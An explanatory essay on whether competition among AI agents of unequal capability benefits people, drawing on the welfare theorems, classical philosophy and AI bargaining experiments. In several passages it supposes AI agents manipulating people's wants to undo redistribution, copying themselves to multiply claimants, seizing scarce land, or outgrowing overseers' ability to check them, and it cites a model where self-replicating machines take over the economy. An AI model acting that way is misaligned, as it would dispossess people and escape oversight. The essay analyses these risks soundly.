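# Whether market competition among AI agents of unequal capability still benefits people

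## What markets promise, and on what conditions

A market is an arrangement in which people and firms exchange goods, services and money on terms that both sides accept. Since Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* of 1776, economists have argued that participants in competitive markets can serve one another while looking after only themselves. In the twentieth century, economists developed this idea into theorems with stated conditions, with people and human-run firms in mind. Some market participants are now AI agents, which are AI systems that search, bargain, set prices and pay with little supervision. These agents differ in capability, meaning how well each achieves its aims, whatever those aims are. Whether competition among them still benefits people depends on which of the theorems' conditions still hold. It also depends on what "benefits" means, because the theorems prove less than is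 commonly thought.

### How exchange creates a gain

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would sell it for as little as 120 euros, and a buyer would pay up to 200. A sale at 150 leaves the buyer 50 euros ahead and the seller 30 ahead. The total of 80 euros is the surplus, the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The sale creates this surplus without anyone making anything, because the bicycle moves to somebody who values it more. A different price would split the 80 euros differently. If both sides can refuse and both know what they are getting, neither will accept a deal that makes them worse off. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) demonstrate both of the theorems below with an example almost as simple, involving two people and two goods.

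An economy of millions has a harder problem, since nobody knows what everybody else wants or can make. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that prices carry just enough of that knowledge. In his example, a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price goes up, and users everywhere economise, most of them without knowing which of the two happened. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, and then to the substitutes for those.

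In his Nobel lecture, *General Economic Equilibrium*, Arrow (1973) traced the formal version of this idea to Léon Walras and others in the 1870s. In that version, all participants face the same prices, and the prices coordinate them. Suppose a pear costs as much as two apples, and a shopper would give up three apples for a pear. The shopper will buy more pears until another pear is worth just two apples to them. Everyone else adjusts to the same prices, so everyone ends up valuing pears and apples at the same rate, and no two people have a swap left that both would welcome.

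### The two welfare theorems

Economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market with a price for everything people care about reaches such an outcome. According to the second, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way.

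A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, one for each good, and an allocation in which every consumer has the bundle they like best among those they can afford, every firm makes the most profit it can, and supply equals demand. Border (2019), in *The welfare theorems and the core of an economy*, states the first welfare theorem: if all consumers are locally nonsatiated, every competitive equilibrium allocation is Pareto efficient. "Locally nonsatiated" means that for any bundle there is another, very close to it, that the consumer likes better, so consumers spend all their money.

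The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some other feasible allocation left everyone at least as well off and one person, Ann, better off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than what they spent, because they could have used the spare money to buy something better. So the new allocation costs more in total than the old one. But its goods must come from what people owned at the start and what firms produce, and firms had already chosen the most valuable production plan at market prices. No feasible allocation can therefore be worth more than the old one, so the better allocation does not exist.

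Border assumes more for the second theorem than for the first. Consumers must prefer more to less, and their rankings must not jump when a bundle changes slightly. Preferences and production must also be convex. Roughly, this means that people like mixtures and that a mixture of two possible production plans is itself possible, which excludes large economies of scale. Then, for any efficient allocation, there are prices at which every firm maximises profit and no consumer could be equally satisfied with a cheaper bundle. If each consumer also has some cheaper bundle available, their own bundle is the best they can afford, and the allocation is a market equilibrium.

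Most of the assumptions sit inside the definitions, so it helps to list them.

- Participants take prices as given. A seller large enough to raise the price by selling less will do so, and some trades worth making never happen.
- Markets are complete: everything that matters to anyone has a price, including delivery at a later date or insurance against a bad event.
- There are no unpriced harms. Each person's satisfaction depends on their own bundle, and a factory that dirties the air pays for it.
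- Buyers know the quality of what they buy.
- Property is secure. People keep what they own until they choose to sell it, and theft does not appear in the proofs at all. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the very idea of voluntary trade presumes a law of property, of contract and of agency.
- Preferences are stable. The ranking that guides a person's choice is also the one that judges the result.

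### Efficient, better than before, good for people

Arrow noted that an allocation might be Pareto efficient and still bring enormous riches to some people and dire poverty to others.

Competitive trade also meets a version of a separate standard, "better than before". Nobody ends up worse off than with no trade at all, because each person could have kept what they started with. For economies of pure exchange, Border proves the stronger result that no group could make every member better off by withdrawing with what its members own and trading only among themselves. People therefore could not *all* gain by walling off an economy of their own from AI agents, though some might. A translator whose customers move to an AI agent is worse off than before the agent arrived, even though the customers gain.

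Being no worse off than without trade is also little help to people who cannot survive without trading. Coles and Hammond (1993) point out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* that standard theory rules out starvation by assuming that everyone can survive without trade. Since trade leaves nobody worse off in the theory, everyone then survives with trade too. If some people cannot survive without trade, the theory no longer guarantees that they will survive with it.

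Neither theorem shows whether an outcome is good for people generally, which depends on how most people's lives go. A small example shows how the standards differ. People hold 10 units of wealth, AI firms hold 90, and everyone spends all their wealth on the 100 plots of land for sale. Each plot costs 1 unit, so people get 10 plots. If the firms' wealth grows to 990 while people still hold 10, each plot costs 10 units and people get only one.

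Both outcomes are efficient, since every plot has a buyer who wants it and an extra plot for people would have to come from the firms. Both are better for people than staying out of the market, since one plot is more than none. Yet people have lost nine tenths of their land, and nobody stole, cheated or broke a contract. The loss came through the price, and a higher price is not among the unpriced harms that the first theorem excludes. (Had people owned the land at the start, the same growth would have made them rich, so a great deal depends on who owns the scarce things when the growth begins.)

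In a market, wants generally count in proportion to the purchasing power behind them. Border, following the economist Negishi, gives the mathematics. With well-behaved preferences, an efficient market outcome maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, and each participant's weight is one divided by the utility they would get from an extra unit of wealth. An extra unit usually adds less utility for the rich, so the rich get more weight. Suppose each side's utility is the logarithm of its land, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The weights are then the two sides' wealth. People get the number of plots x that maximises 10 ln x + 90 ln(100 − x), which is 10. After the firms' wealth grows to 990, people get the x that maximises 10 ln x + 990 ln(100 − x), which is 1. Their share of the total weight has fallen from a tenth to a hundredth, though they want land as much as before.

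Under the second theorem, the remedy is to transfer 90 units from the firms to people before the sale. People then hold 100 of the 1,000 units and get their ten plots back through ordinary trade.

### Agents with a principal and agents with property

The land example leaves open who owns the AI firms' wealth. An AI agent usually acts for a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it buys and sells, and what it earns belongs to the principal. If the AI firms have human shareholders, the example is about inequality between people who own shares and people who do not. If the agents instead hold the wealth themselves and pursue their own aims, their purchases need not benefit any person. Hadfield and Koh describe how the law could make this possible by granting AI agents personhood, as it did with corporations, so that agents could sue, be sued, and hold assets that a court could seize.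 They discuss personhood as a way to make agents accountable for damage, but it would also create a new class of property owner.

When agents do have principals, their purchases may not reflect what the principals want. Nobody can spell out all their wishes in advance, so an agent fills the gaps, sometimes wrongly. Hadfield and Koh distinguish two possible harms. The principal may get a worse bundle, just as if the principal had made the mistake. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, so that a rise in the price of tin no longer means that tin is scarce. The second harm disappears if each buyer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. But agents that are copies of one model are unlikely to err independently, and their errors won't average out if an outsider can steer them all towards one marketplace. Errors can also help consumers. Hadfield and Koh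 cite a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' departures from their principals' wishes push prices down, and consumers can be better off even after accounting for the mistakes.

### What AI participants change in the theorems

The classical theorems assume that the people who choose are the people whose welfare counts, and that everything else is a tool. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) reworks the first theorem without that assumption, for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Each AI system gets one of four labels before trade begins. A tool has no welfare. A delegate chooses for a principal and has no welfare of its own in the model. An "agent", in Perrier's narrow sense, counts because it acts as a self-directed decision-maker in the economy, and a "welfare subject" counts on moral grounds such as sentience. If seven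 conditions hold, the proof about Ann's bundle still works, with rights added to the list of goods.

A companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, covers the second theorem. It also has seven conditions, which are necessary for the standard method of finding prices that support an efficient allocation. If any of them fails, that method no longer certifies the allocation, but another might. The table sorts the main conditions of the two papers by how much they add.

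| Condition in Perrier's papers | Older assumption behind it | How much is new |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule for who has welfare | People count, and nothing else does | Substantive |
| An agent's aims match its principal's, or a priced cost corrects the gap | The chooser is the person affected | Restated |
| No unpriced, ungoverned manipulation of preferences | Stable preferences, no unpriced harms | Partly new |
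| Verifiable quality, origin and liability | Known quality | Restated |
| Direct protection for rights that no payment can replace | Complete markets | Partly new |
| Rules for AI systems that copy, merge or rewrite themselves | A fixed set of participants | Substantive |
| A stable rule for which of an AI system's shifting preferences counts | Stable preferences | New mainly where AI welfare counts |
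| Price-taking, convexity | The same | Unchanged |

The rule about who counts matters most, because it changes what "efficient" means. Suppose that, in the example of the hundred plots, AI systems hold the 990 units for aims of their own. If those systems have welfare that counts, the outcome with one plot for people is efficient. If they do not, the same trades at the same prices are inefficient, because moving the other 99 plots to people would help people and harm nobody who counts. Perrier separates acting autonomously from having welfare, but a wealthy AI system with its own aims and no welfare does not fit well under any of the four labels. A tool's behaviour follows from technology, a delegate has a principal, and agents under the other two labels count by definition. Such a system is arguably the case people should worry about most, and the reworked theorem does not cover it.

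Classical theory also assumes a fixed set of participants in the economy, but an AI system that can make a thousand copies of itself can perhaps create a thousand claimants.

Manipulation, including advertisers' long-standing attempts to change what people want, does a different kind of damage from factory smoke. A tax on smoke can be based on what the neighbours, in their own judgement, would pay to be rid of it. When a seller changes what a buyer wants, the standard for measuring the harm changes too, so somebody has to decide whether the earlier wants or the later ones set the tax. Perrier's paper on the first theorem proposes a corrective price equal to the effect on the person's welfare, which presupposes that this decision has been made. Perrier's paper on the second theorem adds a point about timing. A government announces prices and transfers, hands over the money, and then trade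 begins. An agent that can reshape people's wants between the handover and the trade can undo the plan without touching anyone's money, because people receive their 90 units but no longer want the land.

The condition on delegates adds less, because it comes close to assuming alignment, the agreement between an AI system's aims and those of the people it is meant to serve. It requires that an agent's aims match its principal's, or that some priced cost steer the agent back to the choices the principal would make. Perrier does provide a useful bound. If the agent's valuation of each affordable bundle is off by at most d, measured on the same scale as the principal's welfare, the principal loses at most 2d. In the worst case, the agent overrates the bundle it picks by d and underrates the best one by d.

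Verification is what the economist George Akerlof described as the problem of hidden quality. When AI-generated certificates make fake goods look genuine, both sell at the same price, and buyers can no longer judge quality from the price. Perrier concedes that delegation, manipulation and verification are all familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them far more common and larger in scale. That is an empirical claim, which no theorem can settle. Even a familiar failure can be disastrous, though. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or more AI. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them apart from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI making AI, and human consumption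 falls to zero. The model departs from the textbook only in that buyers cannot fully see what they are buying. It puts no date or probability on this outcome, but it shows how much the textbook result depends on known quality.

### Rough equality and shared concern

The theorems allow any degree of inequality in wealth but much less inequality in power, although the proofs never mention power. A participant strong enough to set prices, seize what others would have sold, or fool whoever checks its goods can violate an assumption on its own. Perrier comes closest to saying this in the paper on the second theorem, which defines a superintelligent economy as one where some AI system exceeds the governing institutions by more than a set factor at some class of tasks, such as verification or enforcement. This definition compares the AI with its regulators and leaves its power over other traders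 to the price-taking assumption. The missing condition is rough equality, meaning that no party is so strong that the others can neither refuse its terms nor hurt it by refusing.

The other condition is shared concern, the weight that participants give to one another's welfare apart from what they gain by it. The theorems seem to require no such concern, but they do assume some restraint. Border remarks that the usual set-up implicitly assumes selfish preferences, and this selfishness is rather mild. Each participant cares only about its own bundle, so nobody enjoys another's loss, and everyone respects property. Long before AI, philosophers asked what happens to fair dealing when one side lacks that restraint and has no need of the other. A good outcome for people also usually requires more than restraint. In the land example it requires a transfer of 90 units, and the second theorem does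 not guarantee that anyone will be willing to make it or strong enough to collect it from the firms.

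## Why rough equality and shared concern were thought necessary

By the time economists proved the welfare theorems in the 1950s, philosophers had been arguing for three hundred years about why people respect one another's property. Some answered that nobody is strong enough to take what belongs to others safely, and others pointed to people's feelings for one another. Both answers were about human beings, who differ in strength only within limits and mostly have some sympathy for each other.

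### Equality as a reason to keep the peace

Hobbes (1651) argued in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal in bodily strength because the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought minds were even more equal than bodies, because practical judgement comes from experience, and everybody gains experience at the same rate.

At first this equality makes people enemies, because two people who want the same thing both have some hope of getting it, and each has reason to strike before the other does. Nobody farms, builds or trades, because anyone might take the result. But equality also gives everyone a reason to stop fighting, since nobody, however strong or clever, can expect to live long in such conditions. So each person gives up the freedom to take whatever they can, provided that others do the same, and together they set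 up a power that punishes cheats, so that fear of punishment makes people keep their promises.

In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes argues that a man whose power nobody could resist would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. He wanted to explain God's right to rule, but the argument applies to any party that the others cannot threaten. Such a party gains no safety by giving up its freedom to take things, so it has no reason to join the agreement that creates property.

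Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species living among us that was rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. We would owe these creatures gentle treatment, Hume thought, but not justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. By justice Hume meant mainly the rules of property and promising, which he valued only because they are useful. Since the strong would suffer no inconvenience from taking what they liked, he concluded that such rules would be useless between them and the creatures. (The rules would have been extremely useful to the creatures, and later critics seized on this.)

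Hume then turned to real cases. People stand in this relation to animals. Europeans had imagined that they stood in it to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". Their abandoning humanity is awkward for his theory, because humanity was the only thing left to protect the weak creatures. In many nations, he added, men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men had the force to keep this up only while they stood together, and women could commonly break up the alliance, so a stronger group's power also depends on whether its members stay united.

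Rawls adopted much of this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions that make cooperation under fair rules both possible and necessary. In these circumstances, goods are moderately scarce and people have different plans for their lives. Their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, and the others can block anyone's plans by uniting.

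In Book Four of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith applied the idea to trade between continents. He thought the discovery of America and of the sea route to India should have benefited everyone, because it let distant regions supply one another's wants. But the native peoples lost those benefits in the terrible misfortunes that followed. Smith blamed an accident of timing, since Europeans then had so much more force that they could commit any injustice with impunity. He hoped that force would one day be equal everywhere, because he believed only mutual fear makes independent nations respect one another's rights. He thought commerce was the most likely way to bring this about, because it spreads knowledge.

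For a long time this hope failed. Over the next century, world trade and Europe's military lead both grew enormously. In 1842, after winning a war against China, Britain made it open more of its ports. Commerce does spread knowledge to the weaker side, but this closes the gap only if the stronger side does not advance faster.

### Butchers, merchants and robbers

Smith's best-known remark about markets seems to imply that concern for others is unnecessary. He wrote that we expect our dinner not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker but from their regard to their own interest. Part of his reason was that each of us needs the help of a great many people, and a lifetime is hardly long enough to make friends with a few.

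Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a society can last among merchants who feel no affection for one another and simply exchange services at an agreed price, but not among people who are always ready to injure each other. Even a gang of robbers must refrain from robbing its own members. He compared kindness to the ornament on a building and justice to the pillar that holds it up. Justice here means not injuring others, which people can often manage "by sitting still and doing nothing".

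Smith thought fear and remorse keep people from harming each other. They fear retaliation from victims and their neighbours, who resent the injury, and they feel remorse when they come to see themselves as others see them. Smith thought fear alone was not enough, because people feel so little for strangers, and have so many chances to hurt them, that without remorse a man would enter a gathering of people as he enters a den of lions. If a trading agent has nothing that works like remorse, only fear of retaliation is left to restrain it, and a much weaker party may be unable to retaliate.

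People in ordinary business often have chances to do harm unnoticed. Arrow wrote in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972) that virtually every commercial transaction contains an element of trust, especially one that takes time. For example, when a builder closes up a wall, the customer might not see the pipes behind it for twenty years. The contract may not mention the pipes, and the builder may be gone before they leak. The customer is protected mostly by the builder's preference not to cheat.

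Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, defended nearly the opposite view. He argued that morality, by which he meant a constraint on self-interest, would have nothing to correct in a perfectly competitive market, where the first welfare theorem holds. One of his conditions for this market is "mutual unconcern", the mild selfishness that the theorem usually assumes, so his model excludes concern as well as malice. If Ann's happiness depends on Bob's, every sale to Bob affects Ann, even though she has no part in it.

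The model allows for superior talent. Gauthier's example is the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who filled arenas that were usually half empty and earned a correspondingly high salary. His skill made him rich but did not let him force anyone to buy a ticket. Rough equality likewise does not require equal skill, as long as other people can still refuse to trade.

Gauthier's market is free of morality only once somebody has set it up. He points out that Smith let people pursue their own interests only as long as they did not violate the laws of justice. The builder's customer is also outside the model, since Gauthier assumes that production and exchange take place under certainty. So he and Arrow disagree less than they seem to, because Arrow was describing real transactions and Gauthier was describing an ideal in which trust is unnecessary.

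### Masters, slaves and the starting point

People also bring holdings to a market that they may have gained by force. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) proposed a rule, which he called the proviso, against improving one's own position by making others worse off. Under this rule, a bargain cannot be fair if it starts from a position that one side gained in that way.

The book illustrates the rule with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on coercion, and they realize that if the slaves agreed to serve voluntarily, the two sides could share the money saved on guards and whips. A hypothetical example shows what is wrong with this bargain. Suppose a slave's work yields 100 a year. The master spends 30 on guards and 10 on the slave's keep, and has 60 left. If the slave worked his own land, far from any master, he would produce 80.

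| Situation | Master gets | Worker gets | Spent on guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Deal that starts from slavery, saving split equally | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| The two never met | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Deal that starts from never having met, gain split equally | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The disagreement point of a deal is what each side ends up with if they fail to agree, and for the first deal it is slavery. The no-interaction baseline is what each side would have had if they had never met. The worker gains 15 from the first deal relative to slavery but loses 55 relative to the no-interaction baseline. The deal still passes a test that looks only at consent and efficiency, because both sides consent to it and nothing is wasted.

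In the story, the former slaves stop serving once the guards have gone, since only coercion had made the terms acceptable. Gauthier concluded that people have reason to keep a bargain only if it did not start from coercion. That is persuasive if the masters cannot rehire the guards, but if they can do so at any time, the 75–25 deal may last indefinitely. Gauthier admitted that, among unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that his theory gives that party no reason to refrain. The proviso thus depends on rough equality. Economists who model trade without secure property start from the case where that equality is missing.

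### Whether people must share aims, and whether the weak have claims

Hayek would have objected to any demand for shared concern. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he argued that the great achievement of markets is to let people live together in peace and benefit one another without agreeing on goals. A believer can buy bread from an atheist, and neither has to approve of what the other does with the bread or the money. Participants need to share only abstract rules about property, contract and injury.

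Hayek's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI agents must have human aims before people can safely trade with them. An agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would still need electricity, and under Hayek's rules it would have to pay for it. But the argument assumes that participants follow the rules, or that somebody can make them. It also assumes that whoever gains from trade has welfare that counts, which may not be true of the pi calculator.

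The philosophers Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum objected to the equality condition on different grounds. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Barry criticised the idea that justice is a bargain for mutual advantage, because the bargain leaves out anyone too weak to be worth bargaining with. People ordinarily think that justice should protect exactly those people. Nussbaum raised a similar objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) on behalf of people with severe disabilities, the citizens of poor countries, and animals. A child who will never be able to work or threaten anyone still has claims on others.

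This objection seems right about what the strong owe the weak, and Hume's conclusion about his imaginary creatures looks like a mistake. But it doesn't answer a separate point about behaviour, that those who can take without consequence often do. If AI agents became vastly stronger than people, people would keep their moral claims but might lose the means of getting anyone to honour them. Nussbaum saw that her view needed another motive, so she included concern for others among people's reasons for cooperating. Many countries support severely disabled people who could never have bargained for that support, which is evidence that such concern can work. But self-interest may also play a part, because the voters who pay for the support know that they or their children may need it one day.

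### When minds are no longer comparable

Hobbes had two reasons for thinking people's minds roughly equal, and neither holds for AI agents. He said that equal time gives everyone equal experience, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once and train the next version on what all of them did. He also left scientific skill out of the comparison because very few people had it, and only in a few subjects, but an AI agent can have it in a great many.

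Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always taken comparable minds for granted. The paper is about a single superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, but the way its safeguards fail is also relevant to markets. One check on an institution can be weak while others hold. For example, outsiders may find a central bank's reasoning hard to follow, but legislators can still question and replace its officials. If an agent is so capable that its overseers cannot judge its performance, the checks weaken together because each depended on that judgement. The seemingly separate protections in a market all depend on someone who can tell good dealing from bad, whether a buyer comparing offers, an auditor inspecting accounts or a court deciding whether somebody broke a contract.

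Rost's conclusion is partly true by definition, because the paper counts a gap in capability as "radical" once it undermines the checks that work in existing institutions. In reply to a similar complaint, Rost says that the same criteria gave mixed results for existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission. That shows the criteria can tell human institutions apart, but not how large a gap has to be before the checks fail. The answer probably differs from one good to another. A buyer can time how fast a piece of software runs without understanding it, and a computer can check a proof that the buyer could never have found, but legal strategy and medical advice are much harder to check. Rost also allows that several superintelligent systems might check one another, which is closer to a market than the paper's main case.

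### Whether one condition can replace the other

When two sides are roughly equal, the weaker one can credibly refuse a deal, because it can walk away or make the stronger side lose something. If they also care about each other, they have a reason to avoid harms that contracts don't mention and courts don't discover.

People could do without equality if those with more power cared enough about them. Hume imagined a world in which everyone cared as much for others as for themselves, and concluded that nobody there would bother with property or promises. Families come close to this. Much less concern may be enough in some cases. In the example of the hundred plots of land, suppose one AI agent is strong enough to seize them all. As before, it values its own land by the logarithm of the number of plots, and it values people's land in the same way but with one ninth of the weight. The agent then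 does best by its own standards if it leaves people 10 plots, which is what they could buy when they held a tenth of all wealth.

That result depends on the agent's appetite for more plots. Suppose instead that every plot it keeps is worth 1 to it, however many it already has, and every plot it leaves to people is worth one ninth. It gives people the same weight as before, but it now takes all 100 plots. People without leverage, meaning a way to make the stronger party lose something, would have to get both the weight and the appetite right in advance, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

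Rost's argument is also relevant here, because Rost assumes an authority that at least tries to fulfil its mandate and still finds failures. One of them draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if they live under a power that could interfere with them at will, even if that power is kind. A reader who cares only about how people's lives go may not accept this standard, but still has reason to worry that a kind ruler can be wrong or can change, and that nobody could resist.

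Inequality among humans may also weaken concern. Breban and Dellemotte read Smith's writings on colonies as saying that Europeans lost their humanity in contact with overseas peoples because a love of domination overrode their sympathy. AI agents may lack both that love of domination and the sympathy. Shmidt (2014), in *The "Progress of the Sentiments" in Hume's Political Philosophy*, explains that in Hume's psychology, sympathy passes from one person to another because human minds are alike in how they feel. An AI agent's concern for people would have to come from another source, presumably its training.

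Equality makes up for a lack of concern less well than concern makes up for a lack of equality. Equals can punish only the harms they notice, which excludes hidden ones such as a builder's faulty pipes. In Hobbes's account, equals with no concern for one another are at war until they set up a common power. Equality among the strong may also do nothing for anyone else. The European empires were fairly evenly matched and competed fiercely, but this did not save the peoples whose land they were competing for. A market in which equally capable AI agents hold one another in check could likewise fail to protect people.

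Rivalry among the strong can help the weak if some of the strong have ties to them. Hume thought women broke up the alliance of men in this way. An AI agent that faithfully serves a human principal would have such a tie, and the principal could use the agent's strength as well as their own to refuse bad terms.

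## How a more capable agent takes more of a bargain

When two people send AI agents to bargain for them, the person with the better agent will often get more of the gain from the deal. This can happen even when neither agent cheats and both people are free to refuse. How much the other person loses depends on the agents' skill, whether there are rivals, and what each side knows.

### What decides the price

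Suppose a seller would accept as little as 20 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 80. The surplus is 60. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for where two such parties would settle. A later version allows for unequal bargaining power. The price p is the one that maximises

(p − 20)^α × (80 − p)^(1 − α),

where α is the seller's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the seller's gain and the second is the buyer's. The maximum is at p = 20 + 60α, so the seller gets a share α of the surplus. With equal power, α is 0.5 and the price is 50. With seller power of 0.7, the price is 62.

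In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, bargaining power, which the formula leaves unexplained, comes from patience. The two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to both. Suppose the reduction is 10% for the seller and 19% for the buyer. A seller who makes the first offer can then claim about 70% of the surplus, because the buyer would lose more by holding out. An AI agent may also gain power by guessing the other side's limit, hiding its own, or opening with a bolder offer.

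A rival can matter more than any of this. Suppose a second buyer would pay up to 70. The two buyers bid until the second drops out, so the first must pay at least 70. The seller's disagreement point has risen from 20 to 70, which leaves only 10 to bargain over. The price is now 75 with equal power and 77 with seller power of 0.7, so the rival has reduced the value of greater skill to the seller from 12 to 2. Rival sellers protect a buyer in the same way. If another seller offers the same item at 25, even a highly skilled seller's agent cannot charge more, provided the buyer's agent finds the other offer.

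The two sides also rarely know each other's limits, so some good deals fail. Suppose a seller values an item at 20 and can make one final offer to a buyer whose limit is equally likely to be 40 or 80. Asking 40 guarantees a sale and a gain of 20. Asking 80 succeeds half the time and gains 30 on average, so the seller asks 80. A buyer with a limit of 40 then walks away, even though a sale at any price between 20 and 40 would have benefited both sides. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result in 1983, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites. When both limits are private and a gain is possible but not certain, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

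A seller's agent that could tell the two kinds of buyer apart would ask one for 80 and the other for 40. This skill can create surplus because no deal would fail, but the seller would take the whole gain from both kinds of buyer.

A more capable agent can improve its principal's result by completing deals a weaker agent would miss, getting a better price in deals either would have made, and avoiding plain errors, such as paying more than an item is worth to the principal. An additional deal usually helps both sides, but a better price comes entirely out of the other side's gain.

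### Better prices for the stronger side

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a strong and a weak agent in a market for real belongings. For one week in December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company let agents built on its Claude models trade for them on the workplace messaging service Slack. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each agent then had 100 dollars to spend and bargained without checking back with anyone. The company ran four markets in parallel with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees did not learn which until they had answered a survey.

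In the mixed markets, people closed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Opus also sold the same goods for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20; the median was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented its owner and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer both times.

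The Opus agents' additional deals may have come at other people's expense. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets, with 186 in the real, all-Opus market and an average of about 199 in the other three. Only one market was all-Opus, so the evidence is limited, but there is no sign that stronger agents increased the total number of deals. Opus agents in the mixed markets may have reached willing partners before Haiku agents did. As Anthropic acknowledges, that could also exaggerate the price differences, because an agent that finds a more eager buyer gets a better price without bargaining any better.

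The employees apparently did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus deals, but not significantly so. Among the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that difference, but a group of 28 is also too small to rule out a modest real preference.

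Several other comparisons found no clear effect. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not sell more often or buy more cheaply. Their goods did sell for about 6 dollars more, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices. So a person with a weaker agent may not be able to make up for the disadvantage by telling it to bargain aggressively.

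The sample was friendly, since the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues and worked for the company whose models they were testing. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey, and most of the deals they judged never took place. A business that profits from every extra dollar would probably push harder than these agents did.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with older models. The researchers collected 100 products, from electronics to houses, and had every pairing of nine models bargain over a sample of them. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5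 was the buyer.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured the cost of a mismatch against a baseline in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargained with itself. Weaker models received 9.5% less on average when selling to DeepSeek-R1, and paid about 2% more when buying from it. Expensive property strongly affects these figures, since the average payment was over a million dollars. The 9.5% is a fall in price, and the percentage fall in profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller 80 and the price drops from 100 to 90.5, the seller loses nearly half the profit.

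Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models, in every pairing, and found large differences among buyers as well as sellers. The buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 61.8%, when OpenAI's o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, to 11.6%, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, then lowered its price fast enough to close the deal. The researchers interpret this as price discrimination, in which the seller starts high and learns from each buyer's resistance how much that buyer will pay.

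A weak agent did worse on both price and number of deals. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and got the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3% on average. It also completed the lowest percentage of worthwhile deals, 86.4%, compared with 98.0% when o3 was the buyer.

Capability alone does not determine how the surplus is split. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In their supply-chain game, a manufacturer with a cost of 30 per unit and a retailer who resells at 60 negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. Between two OpenAI models, the stronger did better in both roles. As a buyer, GPT-5-mini got 41.9% of the surplus against another GPT-5-mini but only 35.2% against the stronger GPT-5.2. As a seller, its share fell from 58.1% to 47.7%.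 The capability ranking did not hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to the OpenAI and Google flagships.

Patience made an even larger difference. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose per round of delay. In the pairings of the two OpenAI models, changing these numbers moved the buyer's share from about 26% to about 67%. Across pairings of identical models, patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split, although that was only 15% of the total variation.

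This is mildly good news for people with weaker agents, because a principal can choose how patient its agent is. Patience may help where aggressive instructions failed in *Project Deal*, possibly because it affects when the agent gives in, while aggressive instructions may affect little more than its tone. But both agents in the supply-chain game knew and accepted the stated costs of delay, whereas a real opponent has no particular reason to believe that an agent can wait.

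### Errors that are worse than no deal

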